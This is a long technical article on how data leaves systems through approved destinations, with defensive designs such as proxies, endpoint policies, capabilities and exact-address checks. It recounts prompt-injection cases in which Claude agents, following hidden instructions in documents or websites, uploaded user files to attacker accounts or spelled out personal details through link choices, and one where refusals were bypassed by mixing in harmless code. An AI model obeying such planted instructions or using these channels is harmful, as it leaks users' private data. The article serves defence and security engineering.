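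Even the check on the host can go wrong. In one of Tuttle's examples, the software treats an empty list as permission to contact any host. In another, the firewall interprets a host name differently from a proxy, a program that passes on requests for other programs. Wildcards, which approve every host name with the same ending, cause a more ordinary problem. Some storage companies put the name of the customer's storage area at the front of the host name, so a wildcard for the company approves every customer's storage area.

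### How files left Claude Cowork through an approved domain

In 2025 Anthropic let the code-running feature of its Claude chat assistant make network requests. The default setting, "Package managers only", limited requests to a short list of domains, mainly sites that supply software packages. Johann Rehberger, who had earlier found the name lookup flaw in Claude Code, noticed that the first entry on the list was api.anthropic.com, the address of Anthropic's own service.

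That service includes the Files API, which lets customers upload whole files. The API key in the request determines which customer's account receives the file. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Rehberger shows that an attacker could hide instructions and their own key in a document. When the user asked Claude to summarise the document, Claude retrieved the user's last conversation, saved it as a file and used the attacker's key to upload it to the attacker's account.

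Rehberger put the limit for one upload at 30 MB. Sending that much data through name lookups of 125 bytes each would take 240,000 lookups. The attack worked on his first try, but Claude then refused it for some time, apparently because a readable key in a document looked suspicious. He got past the refusals by mixing in harmless code.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 October 2025. The report was closed within an hour as a model safety issue outside the scope of Anthropic's programme for security reports. On 30 October Anthropic confirmed that such flaws were in scope and that closing the report had been a mistake. Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that Claude could be tricked into sending data to third parties, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it did anything unexpected. Rehberger thought users might still assume the default setting was safe.

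In January 2026 Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work. Cowork ran code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and could use a folder the user selected. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that the same flaw affected the new product:

1. The user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents.
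2. The user uploads a document found online that claims to teach Claude how to analyse such files. It contains instructions in text too small and pale to see.
3. The user asks Cowork to analyse the folder with the help of this document.
4. Claude follows the hidden instructions and uploads the largest file it can find to Anthropic, using the attacker's key.
5. The attacker opens the file in their own account and asks Claude questions about it.

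Cowork never asked the user for approval. The stolen file, a loan estimate, contained financial figures and parts of social security numbers. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a small model, for this demonstration, but in a separate test Claude Opus 4.5 also sent customer records to an attacker's account. The allowlist worked as intended, and the virtual machine blocked almost every other domain. Anthropic had fixed the host in advance, but the attacker could still choose at run time which account received the data.

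### Anthropic's repair

Anthropic fixed Cowork by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine. Each machine has its own session token with limited rights, and the proxy passes a request to api.anthropic.com only if it carries that token, so a request with an attacker's key never leaves the machine. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from another address. Rehberger had proposed nearly the same rule in October, that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

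Anthropic's servers couldn't easily have made this check, because an upload from Cowork with the attacker's key looks the same there as an upload the attacker makes at home. The check is easier to make in the virtual machine, where the request's origin and the token it should carry are both known.

Code that gained full control of the machine might be able to interfere with a proxy running inside it. Vercel runs its firewall outside the virtual machine for this reason. Rehberger first found the flaw in the chat assistant's code execution feature, but Anthropic describes its repair for Cowork, so organisations that use the chat feature should check it separately.

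Approving a domain lets the agent use every function there. Cowork needed api.anthropic.com to send requests to the model, but the same entry also allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now thinks an entry is better understood as a grant of capabilities.

For each domain on the list, a reviewer can ask what a stranger with an account there could receive. A code-hosting site may be on the list for downloads, but it also lets people publish files. The session token protects only Anthropic's own address, and Rehberger warned that other domains on the default list might permit similar attacks.

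### Stolen card details in Google Analytics

Websites had the same problem years earlier. A site can send the visitor's browser a Content Security Policy (CSP), a set of rules that lists the places a page may load material from or send data to. If an attacker inserts code into the page, these rules can stop the code from sending what visitors type to the attacker's server. However, many sites approve Google Analytics, a service that collects statistics about a site's visitors, and Särud (2018) described a way to bypass CSP through that service.

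All Google Analytics customers sent their data to the same address, and an account number in the query string (the part after the question mark) determined who received it. The CSP standard ignores query strings when it compares an address with a site's rules, so the site can't approve its own account number and reject others.

In June 2020, HUMAN Security's *Exfiltrating User's Private Data Using Google Analytics to Bypass CSP* demonstrated this on Twitter's login page. The page's Content Security Policy (CSP) allowed Google Analytics, so a short script could send a username and password to the researchers' own Analytics account, disguised as the name of a visited page. The researchers inserted the script themselves, so the test did not measure how easily an attacker could have changed Twitter's page. They also found that about 210,000 of the 3 million most popular domains used CSP, and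 that 17,000 of these, or 8%, allowed Google Analytics.

Thieves were already using the method. Sansec's *Digital skimmer runs entirely on Google, defeats CSP* (2020) describes a campaign the company had tracked since 17 March in several dozen online shops. The thieves stored their code on a Google storage service and sent encrypted card details to their own Google Analytics account. Kaspersky's *Web skimming with Google Analytics* reports about two dozen infected sites in Europe and the Americas. This was probably the same campaign, since both security companies found the same debugging switch and notes in clumsy English.

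The thefts probably depended on more than getting past CSP. Only 7% of the domains in HUMAN Security's survey had CSP rules, so on most sites a thief could have sent the data anywhere. Using Google's servers also made the traffic look normal to other security products.

Google told reporters it had suspended the offending accounts, according to TechBeacon. This stopped the known thieves, but anyone could open another account. HUMAN Security suggested that services put the account number in the path or the host name, where CSP can check it. A site can also have the browser send its measurements to the site's own server, which adds the account number and forwards them to Google. The page's CSP rules then don't need to include Google Analytics.

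### Limiting cloud storage to an organisation's own accounts

Cloud storage poses the same risk on a larger scale. Amazon Web Services lets any customer create storage areas called buckets in its S3 service. A company that keeps its backups in S3 has to let its machines contact the service, but an attacker can have a bucket there too. If the firewall checks only that traffic is going to S3, a program inside the company can copy the backups into the attacker's bucket.

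Listing the company's own buckets would prevent this, but a large company may have thousands of them and create more every day. AWS offers a rule based on ownership instead. A customer can connect its private network to S3 through a private entry point, called an endpoint, and attach an endpoint policy that controls which requests may pass. The default policy allows all requests, including those that use another customer's credentials or go to another customer's bucket.

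An administrator can add two conditions. The first, aws:ResourceOrgID, requires the bucket to belong to the company's own organisation, which in AWS means a group of accounts under common management. The second, aws:PrincipalOrgID, requires the credentials in the request to belong to that organisation. They stop different requests:

- A program uses the company's credentials to write to an attacker's bucket. The first condition blocks it.
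- A program uses an attacker's credentials to write to the attacker's bucket, as in the Cowork case. Both conditions block it.
- A program uses an attacker's credentials to write to a company bucket that someone has mistakenly opened to outsiders. Only the second condition blocks it.

AWS can enforce these rules without the company decrypting anything, because S3 reads each request anyway and has a record of who owns each bucket. The endpoint also identifies which customer's network the request came from, information that Anthropic's servers didn't have. Google and Microsoft offer comparable controls for their own clouds.

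The policy applies only to requests that pass through the endpoint. If the company's machines can also reach S3 over the open internet, a program can bypass the policy that way, so the administrator has to close or filter that route. The policy also needs exceptions for some legitimate traffic, such as system updates downloaded from Amazon's own buckets. These exceptions are safer if they allow only reading.

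### When an approved site passes the data on

A redirect is a reply that sends a program to a different address. Websites use redirects for moved pages, logins and click counting. Some sites take the destination from the link itself. If a site doesn't restrict that destination, anyone can write a link that starts at a trusted domain and leads to their own server.

Suppose a tool checks that a link points to an approved site, then opens it with a standard web library that follows redirects automatically. An attacker persuades the agent to open a link to the approved site that contains the attacker's address with a secret added to it. The site redirects to that address, and the library sends the secret to the attacker. Some redirects also make the library repeat the whole request, so an uploaded file can reach the attacker too.

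A firewall that checks every connection will block a redirect to the attacker's host unless that host is also on the list. A tool that does its own checking should turn off automatic redirects or check each new address before opening it. A redirect to another account on an approved host can still get through. A CSP rule that names a path won't stop this, because after a redirect the browser checks the host but ignores the path. HUMAN Security's idea of putting an account number in the address therefore gives more protection when the number is in the host name rather than the path. Redirects are also one reason OpenAI checks exact addresses instead of trusting whole sites.

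An approved server that contacts the attacker itself is harder to stop. Many services fetch an address on request, for instance to translate a page or import a picture. The firewall can check only the connection to the approved service, because the service makes the second connection from its own network. The headers that Anthropic's proxy blocks could have caused such a fetch. In *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, Smalley (2026) reports a related flaw in Vercel Sandbox that could pass data to an attacker's server through the way an approved server handles a certificate. Vercel had not fixed the flaw by 13 October 2026.

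Data can also leave by a route that the allowlist doesn't cover. BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (March 2026) disclosed that an AWS code sandbox still allowed public DNS lookups, which can carry data in the name being looked up. It also reported that AWS considered this intended behaviour. AWS nevertheless closed the route on 15 April.

### When the attacker has the right credentials

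Restricting traffic to one account protects the data only if the attacker can't get into that account. In November 2026 the security company Darktrace used a simulated company network to test what happens when an attacker does get in. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* describes the test.

The researchers started with control of a developer's machine and found the developer's Claude credentials on it. They used these to create a memory store in the developer's workspace, which is a set of text files that agents can keep between sessions. They wrote jobs into one file, and Claude Code on the developer's machine read them, carried them out and wrote the results into another file. After nine jobs, Claude Code had explored the network, found a password and downloaded a 1 GB file. It then split the file into three pieces and uploaded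 them to the Files API.

All the jobs, results and stolen data passed through api.anthropic.com, which Claude Code has to contact anyway. A rule that allowed only the developer's own account would not have stopped the upload, because the attacker was using that account. Darktrace told Anthropic about the test but made no formal report because it had found no vulnerability. It has not seen attackers use the technique. It tested only Anthropic's platform, though it says OpenAI has an equivalent file-upload function.

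Anthropic's session token is a stricter control than a rule about accounts. A proxy like the one in Cowork would reject a stolen API key, even the user's own, because it isn't the token for that session. But the agent could still use the correct token to save a file to the user's account. An attacker with a separate key to that account might then read the file without going through the proxy.

The remaining protection is to make credentials harder to steal and less useful if stolen. Darktrace recommends keys that expire quickly and permit only a few functions. In its test, an ordinary API key gave access to memory stores. The credentials Claude Code receives when a user logs in through OAuth, a standard for granting limited access, would not have given that access. Defenders can also watch for unusual uploads, as with other transfer tools.

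Keeping credentials out of the sandbox helps only if the program holding them sends them to the right place. Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in virtual machines, uses a proxy outside the machine to add credentials to requests. According to PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk*, a change to a third-party add-on could send credentials to a destination the developer had never approved. Docker fixed this flaw in version 0.55.0, released on 30 November 2026.

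The table shows which parts of the destination and which credential each control fixed. The AWS storage row describes a network without an endpoint policy.

| Case | Fixed | Free | What closed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | Host | Path, account, credential | A proxy that passes only the session's own token |
| Google Analytics | Host | Path and account; no credential needed | Google suspended the known accounts, but CSP still ignores query strings |
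| AWS storage | Host | Path, account, credential | An endpoint policy limited to the organisation, with no other route to S3 |
| Redirect from a trusted site | First host | Next host, path and account | Refusing redirects, or checking each new address |
| AWS code sandbox | Hosts for direct connections | Names in lookups | AWS closed the route in April 2026 |
| Vercel Sandbox | Host the sandbox contacts | Host the approved server contacts | No fix as of 13 October 2026 |
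| Darktrace's test | Host; a rule could also have fixed the account | Path; the attacker held a valid credential | Nothing to patch; short-lived, limited keys reduce the risk |
| Docker Sandboxes | Credential | Host that received it | Version 0.55.0 sends credentials only to approved destinations |

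## How can the destination be fixed when the tool is built?

An allowlist checks the destination that a caller names, while a stricter design gives the caller no parameter for naming one. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches using AI agents and a system that holds records for many hotels. In one version, the agent named a hotel and the tool checked that the user was entitled to its records. Some users are entitled to several hotels' records, so an agent working on one hotel could ask for another's and pass the check. When given a plausible pretext, agents asked for another hotel's records in 26 of 41 trials, and the tool supplied them every time.

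The researchers then removed the parameter, so the agents could no longer specify a different hotel when calling the tool. In 12 of 56 trials, the agents still got the records by forging the stored setting that listed which hotels the session could access. The experiment tested where a tool reads from, but a tool that sends data needs the same two protections. It should have no parameter for the destination, and the destination should be stored where the caller can't change it.

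### An address in the code, or a short code

The simplest method is to compile the address into the program, as Tymshare's developers did with the name of the compiler's statistics file. No user could send the statistics anywhere else. However, Hardy points out that the statistics file still needed protection. A user could have given its name as the destination for debugging output and overwritten the statistics, just as someone overwrote the bills.

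Compiling an address into the program doesn't limit what the program sends. If the address is a domain name, whoever owns the domain receives the data. If the developer lets the registration lapse and a stranger buys the domain, every copy of the program still in use will send its data to the stranger, who can also get a valid certificate for the name. The program can prevent this by checking that the server holds a key the developer chose in advance.

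When a tool needs several destinations, the caller can pick a short code that the tool looks up in a fixed table. A code such as "B" is too short to contain an address or a password. Comparing a full address with a list of permitted ones can also work, but the tool then has to recognise every way of writing the same address. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) describes a tool that let the agent supply the address of a gateway server. An attacker who influenced the agent could name their own server, and the tool would send its login token there as soon as it connected. OpenClaw's developers fixed this by making the tool convert the address to a standard form, accept only the local machine or a remote address that the operator has configured, and reject anything else before connecting.

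Even short codes need an exact comparison. During development, Baig and colleagues found that their program accepted digits from other scripts, such as Arabic, and converted them to ordinary numbers. Several group names that looked different to an administrator could therefore give access to the same hotel. They fixed this by accepting only the digits 0 to 9, with no leading zeros. A table also lets the caller choose between destinations, and that choice can carry a little information. Anyone who can edit the table can also add a destination.

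### Signed settings

A program can read its destination from a configuration file at deploy time and check a digital signature on that file. If a user or an agent edits the file, the signature no longer matches and the program refuses to send. Baig and colleagues' design also uses a signature to protect its list of permitted hotels. The server takes the list only from a login token signed by the organisation's identity service, and discards any identity information the caller adds to the request. The 12 forgeries in their experiment happened where the agent could rewrite the list.

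A signature proves who approved a setting, but the setting may still be wrong. If an administrator signs the wrong address, the program will send data there. An attacker may also be able to restore an old file whose signature is still valid, so the file needs a version number or an expiry date that the program checks. The program must also keep the key for checking signatures where the caller can't replace it, and must not fall back to an unsigned address when the signed file is missing.

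### Capabilities

Hardy proposed giving the compiler capabilities instead of file names. A capability both identifies a file and permits writing to it, so nobody has to compare names or check permissions separately. The system would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and each user would give it another for the debugging output. The compiler would have to specify which capability it was using for each write. A user with no right to change the billing file would have no capability for it to give the compiler.

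Hardy's team feared that capabilities would take up most of the system's storage. By his account, their capability systems were usually smaller than comparable systems, because capabilities replaced many other mechanisms. Hardy worked for the company that developed KeyKOS, one of these systems, so he was not neutral.

Cloudflare offers a similar design to customers who run programs on its network. When customers deploy a program, they connect it to a service through what Cloudflare calls a binding. Any request the program makes through that binding goes to that service, whatever host name the program puts in the address. The program never handles a key for the service, so it can't log the key by mistake.

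Bindings also prevent some server-side request forgery. Suppose an attacker gives a website the address of its own internal login service instead of the address of a picture. The attack fails because the site fetches pictures with ordinary requests, which can reach only the public internet. When Cloudflare described the design, programs placed in front of a customer's own web server were an exception, because ordinary requests could still reach that server directly. Cloudflare planned to close this gap with another kind of binding. It also acknowledged that bindings were not a full capability system, because one program could not pass a binding to another.

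A program with bindings can still leak data through an ordinary request to the public internet. For untrusted or AI-generated code, Cloudflare's *Egress control* therefore recommends blocking all outside access and supplying only the bindings the code needs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) applies a similar restriction through a programming language's type rules, which let an agent's code use only the capabilities in its environment.

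A capability fixes the destination only if it is specific enough. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that issues a signed token for each tool call an agent proposes that meets a policy written in advance. In the paper's banking example, the token allows one transfer within 30 seconds. But it covers transfers in general, so the system needs a separate check on who receives the money. No attack succeeded in either of two collections of prompt injection tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the agent. The researchers ran each test once, and note that the system can't make up for a policy that permits too much.

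### Credentials for one account

Even when the host is fixed, a caller who can supply a credential can still choose the account. The tool can prevent this by attaching its own credential and refusing any other, as Anthropic's proxy for Cowork does. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes how code in a sandbox can send a request without a credential and have a program outside add one before forwarding it. That program also has to remove or reject any credential the code supplies, or the code could still choose the account.

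A credential can be limited to one recipient. The July 2026 specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI agents to tools, requires a tool's server to check that each access token was issued for that server. It also forbids servers from passing a caller's token to another service. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) attributes the stricter rules partly to confused deputy failures.

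An attacker who is sent such a token by mistake can do little with it, because other servers will reject it. Any data sent with the token has still leaked, so this measure limits the damage from a wrong destination but doesn't stop the tool from sending to one. If several people can open the intended account, they can all read what the tool stores there.

### Payloads the tool makes itself

When a tool generates its own payload, as iperf3 does by default, the caller can't put a file in it, but the designer still has to check everything else the caller can set. For instance, ESnet's iperf3 manual lists options for a title and an "extra data" string to label the results. If a tool sends such labels to the server with its other settings, they can carry a password even though the payload is random. The caller also mustn't be able to set the random number generator's seed, because the seed could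 encode secret data that the receiver might be able to work out from the payload.

*Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (2026) proposes making such changes automatically before release, by removing free-form payloads from an agent's tools and restricting where network tools can send data. Shortening text fields is a weaker measure. *Causality Laundering* (2026) calls optional text parameters the most common route for exfiltration and limits them to 50 characters. A field with four fixed choices can carry only 2 bits, but 50 characters from a set of 64 can carry 50 × 6 = 300 bits, more than twice the size of a 128-bit key.

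Removing a feature that nobody needs is safer still, as Log4j's developers found when they took out message lookups. But the remaining features can still leak data, and people who relied on the removed one may switch to something worse. An engineer who loses iperf3's file option may copy a real customer file to a test server by hand. A tool that measures local disk speed without sending anything would meet the same need. Developers should avoid keeping a hidden switch that restores the feature, since someone is likely to turn it on during an emergency and forget to turn it off.

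### Redesigning a bandwidth tester

Several of these patterns can be combined in one small tool. Version 0 of an imaginary bandwidth tester works like iperf3 with its file option:

```
run_test(server, file, seconds):
    connection = open(server)
    until the time is up:
        send the next part of file
    return speed
```

A hostile caller can use the program to send any server any file the program can read. At 1 Gbit/s, a 60-second test transfers up to 7.5 GB.

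Version 1 drops the file and generates the payload:

```
run_test(server, seconds):
    connection = open(server)
    until the time is up:
        send new random bytes
    return speed
```

The caller can no longer send a file as filler, but can still put a secret in the server's name. Looking up that name sends up to about 125 bytes to whoever owns the domain, even if the test never starts, so one call is enough to leak a 40-byte key. The caller can also encode a few more bits in the length of the test.

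Version 2 replaces the server's name with one of three site codes and limits the duration to whole seconds:

```
SITES = fixed table: A, B, C -> numerical address and server key

run_test(site, seconds):
    if site is not exactly A, B or C: refuse
    if seconds is not a whole number from 1 to 60: refuse
    connection = open(SITES[site]), checking the server key
    until the time is up:
        send new random bytes
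    return speed
```

The table holds numerical addresses, so the program doesn't look up any names. There are 3 × 60 = 180 possible calls, so each carries at most log₂ 180 ≈ 7.5 bits, and leaking a 128-bit key would take at least 18 calls. Only someone who can observe the tests, such as a person who runs one of the sites or watches the network, can read those bits.

A caller can leak the key faster by using only one-second tests. Each test then carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, from the choice of site, so the whole key takes 81 tests. Without a rate limit, those tests take 81 seconds plus the time to connect. A rate limit couldn't protect a key from name lookups, which can carry the whole key in one call, but it helps here because no single test can do that. If the designer fixes the duration at ten seconds and allows one test an hour, leaking the key through the choice of site takes 81 hours.

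The caller can also signal through the time of the call. Choosing one of three sites and one of 60 minutes for the hourly test gives 3 × 60 = 180 possibilities again, or 7.5 bits an hour. To reduce the leak to zero, the program has to run the tests on a fixed schedule and visit the sites in a fixed order. That suits routine monitoring, but an engineer looking for a fault usually needs to run a test at once. For most organisations, leaking a few bits per call to three sites of their own will be an acceptable risk.

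Version 3 adds a network rule, outside the program's control, that permits connections only to the three sites. The rule protects against mistakes in version 2. For example, if a caller found a forgotten option that accepts an address, the rule would block the connection. It has to cover name lookups too, or the option could leak a secret before the connection failed. The three sites also shouldn't share numerical addresses with strangers' servers. The rule doesn't reduce the 7.5 bits per call that a caller can send by using the tester normally.

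### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. The servers have to decrypt a request to answer it, so Apple needed to keep logs and maintenance tools from leaking its contents. Apple gives the example of a company that promises not to log certain data, then accidentally captures that data with routine logging added in a later version.

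Apple left out the general-purpose logging system found on most servers. Besides answers to users, a server can send out only logs and metrics whose types and structure developers specified in advance, and several layers of review check them for user data. An engineer can see these measurements but can't make a running server upload anything new. Apple also left out interactive debugging tools and remote shells, which let an administrator type commands on a distant machine.

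These restrictions mainly limit the payload. To stop someone from loading a program that ignores them, each server runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for it, and nobody can add code while the server is running. Apple publishes a fingerprint of every release in a public log that Apple can't alter without detection. Before sending a request, the user's device checks the server's proof that it is running a logged release, and encrypts the request so that only such servers can read it.

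Outsiders can therefore test some of Apple's promises. Apple publishes the software images and provides tools for running them on a Mac. According to its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, it has also released the source code of the program that filters outgoing logs. But Apple can take up to 90 days to publish an image after entering it in the transparency log, so a faulty release could handle requests before outside researchers examine it. A permitted metric might also reveal more than its designers intended. Researchers can look for such mistakes because the list of data that can leave is short and fixed.

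### Snowflake's export settings

Snowflake stores and analyses data for other companies. Its customers often need to export tables to files, and by default a user can type the address and credentials of an outside storage area into the export command. Snowflake (2020) warned that a dishonest employee could use this to copy sensitive data to a personal account, and that an honest one might choose a storage area without proper protection.

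Snowflake lets an administrator list approved locations in an object called a storage integration. Users then export to a named "stage", which contains the address and refers to the integration. When someone runs an export, Snowflake checks that the stage's address is on the integration's list and writes the files using an identity stored in the integration, so the user doesn't need a storage credential. For Microsoft's cloud, Snowflake's *CREATE STORAGE INTEGRATION* specifies that one integration can log in to only one customer's account, so exports to another customer's storage won't work.

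Registering storage doesn't block other exports. Snowflake has four settings for that, and all are off by default.

| Setting | Effect when an administrator turns it on |
|---|---|
| PREVENT_UNLOAD_TO_INLINE_URL | Users can't export to an outside address typed into the command |
| REQUIRE_STORAGE_INTEGRATION_FOR_STAGE_CREATION | New stages for private outside storage must use an integration |
| REQUIRE_STORAGE_INTEGRATION_FOR_STAGE_OPERATION | Users can't move data through existing stages that contain their own credentials for private storage |
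| PREVENT_UNLOAD_TO_INTERNAL_STAGES | Users can't export to file storage inside Snowflake |

If an administrator turns on only the second setting, old stages still work and users can still type in an address. A Tenable configuration check recommends the first setting as protection against both thieves and employees' mistakes.

Who can change a setting matters as much as its value. Snowflake's *Changes to the PREVENT_UNLOAD_TO_INLINE_URL and PREVENT_UNLOAD_TO_INTERNAL_STAGES parameters* describes a 2025 update to the block on internal exports. Before the update, any user could set the block at user level and so remove their own restriction. Now only account administrators can set it. By default, only they can create an integration, too. They can still undo the integration's protection by entering an asterisk as the approved location, which allows every storage area the integration's identity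 can reach.

Thefts in 2024 show why the block on internal exports exists. Thieves used stolen passwords to log in to many companies' Snowflake accounts. According to TechNadu's *Around 165 Snowflake Customers Impacted in the Data Theft Incident*, they created stages, copied tables into them, compressed the files and downloaded them. Restricting outside storage doesn't prevent this, because the exports go to Snowflake's own storage. The block on internal exports would, but the thieves also downloaded individual tables with ordinary queries, which none of the four settings prevents. SecurityWeek reported that Mandiant's investigators blamed the trade in stolen passwords and poor protection of logins, and found no especially new technique. Snowflake customers can also restrict the network addresses from which users may log in, which limits where a thief can receive query results.

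### Checking that the destination is fixed

A reviewer can start at each place where the program opens a connection or looks up a name, and trace the address back to everything that can influence it. These influences may include parameters, configuration files, environment variables, plugins, files in a project folder and replies from other servers. The review should include read-only tools. *CapLite* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, treats an address as a form of authority even in these tools, because fetching an attacker's address in itself has an effect outside the program.

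The published list of a tool's parameters isn't enough to fix its destination, because the list can be inaccurate or out of date. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns of this and mentions systems that reconstruct the description from the code. A single fix may also not cover every route. OpenClaw's developers made parallel fixes in two parts of the program because the same kind of address could enter through either.

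The reviewer should then try every route for replacing the destination with the address of a test server. The test passes only if nothing reaches that server and no program looks up its name. An error message isn't enough, because the program may have sent a login token before reporting the error. Developers should run these tests before each release, because a later change can add a new override. Baig and colleagues did this for the part of their system that hides personal details, with tests that try plausible switches for turning it off and confirm that none works.

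They also compare the table their software relies on with the real database in every test run. When they introduced this check, it found three wrong entries, one of which had caused the system to return deleted records. A table of site codes needs a similar check that each address still belongs to the intended site. Testing would also catch a mistake described in Snowflake's documentation. If an administrator puts quotation marks around a whole list of blocked locations instead of each location, Snowflake ignores the list.

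Redirects and proxy settings are easy to miss because a library often handles them. Many web libraries read a proxy's address from an environment variable, so a program with a fixed address may still connect to a proxy that the caller chose. Encryption normally keeps the proxy from reading the contents, unless the caller can also make the program trust the proxy's certificate. The tool should turn off redirects, ignore proxy settings from the caller's environment and use its own list of trusted certificates. If an organisation requires a proxy, an administrator can set its address when deploying the tool.

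All these tests should use the version that customers receive, because it can differ from the source code that a reviewer read. For example, someone may have left in a debugging option or built the release from an older copy of the code. Developers can publish a signed fingerprint of each release so that customers can detect a changed file. If the build is reproducible (the same source code always produces an identical program), outsiders can also confirm that the release came from the published code.

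### Objections, and when to choose deploy time

If the address is compiled into the code, customers who run the receiving server themselves have to modify the program or send their data to the developer. It is better to set the address at deployment when the person installing the program knows more than its developers about who should receive the data, for example because it must stay in one region. Cloudflare adds that a team usually wants to test the same code it will release, so the code can't contain the name of the real database. A developer who writes in the name of a test database may also forget to change it before release.

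The caller must then be unable to change the setting. An administrator can store it in a protected file or a binding, and the program should offer no way to override it at run time. On a personal laptop the administrator and the caller may be the same person, so the setting won't stop that person from leaking data. It can still restrict an AI agent that runs under a separate account without permission to change the file.

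Addresses also change, and a program with an old one may stop working. If the address is compiled into the program, the developer can keep the old server running until customers have updated. If it is in a signed configuration, an administrator can replace it without replacing the program. When a Snowflake administrator deletes an integration and recreates it under the same name, existing stages lose their connection to it because they refer to it by a hidden identifier, not by name. Someone has to reconnect each stage, which is inconvenient but prevents a new integration from taking over the old one's role just by having the same name.

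Engineers may object most strongly to losing their tools in an emergency. When a service fails, they may need information that nobody thought to include in the permitted logs. Apple still allows no special access to its servers during an outage, partly because an administrator trying to save data from a failing server could copy users' private data by mistake. A company with fewer engineers may find this rule too strict. It could instead keep detailed diagnostics on the affected machine, or prepare a separate diagnostic version that a second person must approve and that stops working after a few hours. Both options are slower than typing a new upload address, but neither requires the ordinary tool to accept one.

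A fixed destination also can't protect data after an attacker breaks into the receiver, as happened at Okta. The sender can reduce the loss by encrypting the data with a key that the receiving server doesn't hold. For instance, a log server can store encrypted files that only the analysts' separate machine can open. Apple encrypts each request for only some of its servers, so an attacker who controls one can read only a small share of requests. In the redesigned bandwidth tester, a compromised site would receive random bytes and learn when each test ran and for how long.

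## What can be done when the destination cannot be known in advance?

A bandwidth tester can work with a table of three sites, but a web browser or an email program can't work from a fixed list. The designer of such a tool can instead restrict where addresses come from. If an address existed before the agent read a secret, the agent can't have put the secret in it. The tool can therefore open that address without any information about the site, and refuse any address the agent composed itself.

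### Addresses that are already public

In ChatGPT, an agent opens an address automatically only if an independent crawler has already recorded that exact address on the public web (OpenAI, *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link*, 2026). A crawler is a program that discovers pages by scanning the web, as search engines do. OpenAI's crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts, so an address it has recorded is unlikely to contain a particular user's secret.

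The crawler has to be independent because, if it also collected addresses from conversations, an address containing a secret could get into its records and then pass the check. The match has to be exact because otherwise an attacker could have the agent add a secret to the end of a public address, and the result could still pass.

OpenAI considered using a list of trusted sites but found it too weak, because a trusted site can redirect to an untrusted one. It also found the list too strict, because people visit far more than a few well-known sites, and frequent warnings teach them to click without thinking. Redirects matter less under the exact-address rule, because a redirect can't pass on a secret that the address doesn't contain.

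If the crawler hasn't seen an address, ChatGPT either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation. In March 2026 OpenAI described a version of the warning that shows the user what the agent would send. The same mechanism covers page visits in OpenAI's Atlas browser and both searches and page visits in Deep Research, its tool for longer investigations. A designer who copies the rule should check the address before the program looks up the host name, because the lookup alone can leak a secret.

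OpenAI claims only that the rule stops an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself. A page that passes the check may still contain false information or a prompt injection, and the injection may lead the agent to leak data through a different tool.

The rule also protects only the products that apply it. Johann Rehberger reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in early 2023. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, OpenAI added a check that December, but Rehberger found ways around it, and parts of the macOS and iOS apps lacked it. OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025. Rehberger warns that some OpenAI developers may still not know about the check and so leave it out of new features. Sending every request through one shared component that performs the check would reduce that risk.

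### Addresses from the user or a search

Anthropic chose a different test for Claude's web fetch tool. Willison (2025) reported when the tool came out that Claude could fetch only addresses that came from the user, a web search or a page it had already fetched, not addresses it had composed. The software around the model enforces this, so even if Claude obeys an instruction to add a secret to an address, the fetch fails.

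Willison noticed that the tool can accept addresses the user didn't write, because developers who build their own applications on Claude often paste emails or documents into the user's message. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison adds that developers can also limit the tool to certain domains, although domains that can't leak data are hard to find.

The permission to follow links on fetched pages was more dangerous. Willison (2026) described how Ayush Paul used it against the Claude chat app, which can remember a user's earlier conversations. Paul built a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet, leading to pages with further links. The site gave Claude a false reason to spell out the user's name by following the links. Claude hadn't composed any of the addresses, so every request passed the check, and Paul could read the name from the pages Claude requested. He also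 obtained the user's home city and employer. The site showed the instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made the trick harder for others to notice.

The attacker here writes all the addresses, and the agent leaks the secret by choosing among them. Each choice among 26 letters carries log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits, so following ten links leaks about 47 bits. There are 26¹⁰ (about 141 trillion) possible ten-letter sequences, but the attacker doesn't need to prepare a page for each because the server can create pages when Claude requests them. OpenAI's rule would have blocked most of these pages, since no crawler could have recorded them all.

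Anthropic fixed the flaw by stopping the tool from following links it finds on fetched pages. This makes the tool less convenient, because when an article links to its source, Claude can fetch that source only if a search returns it or the user supplies the address.

### What the choice of page still reveals

Both companies' rules leave a smaller version of this channel open. Suppose an attacker owns 64 pages that OpenAI's crawler has recorded, and an injected instruction assigns a meaning to each. From one visit, the attacker learns which of the 64 pages the agent chose, which is log₂ 64 = 6 bits. Leaking a 240-bit key therefore takes 240 ÷ 6 = 40 visits.

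Rehberger described this method in 2023, and OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges it, according to Embrace The Red. Rehberger points out that 36 pages are enough, one for each letter and digit, and that a larger blog probably has that many in the index already. An attacker could also use 4,096 pages, in which case each visit would carry 12 bits and sending the key would take 20 visits.

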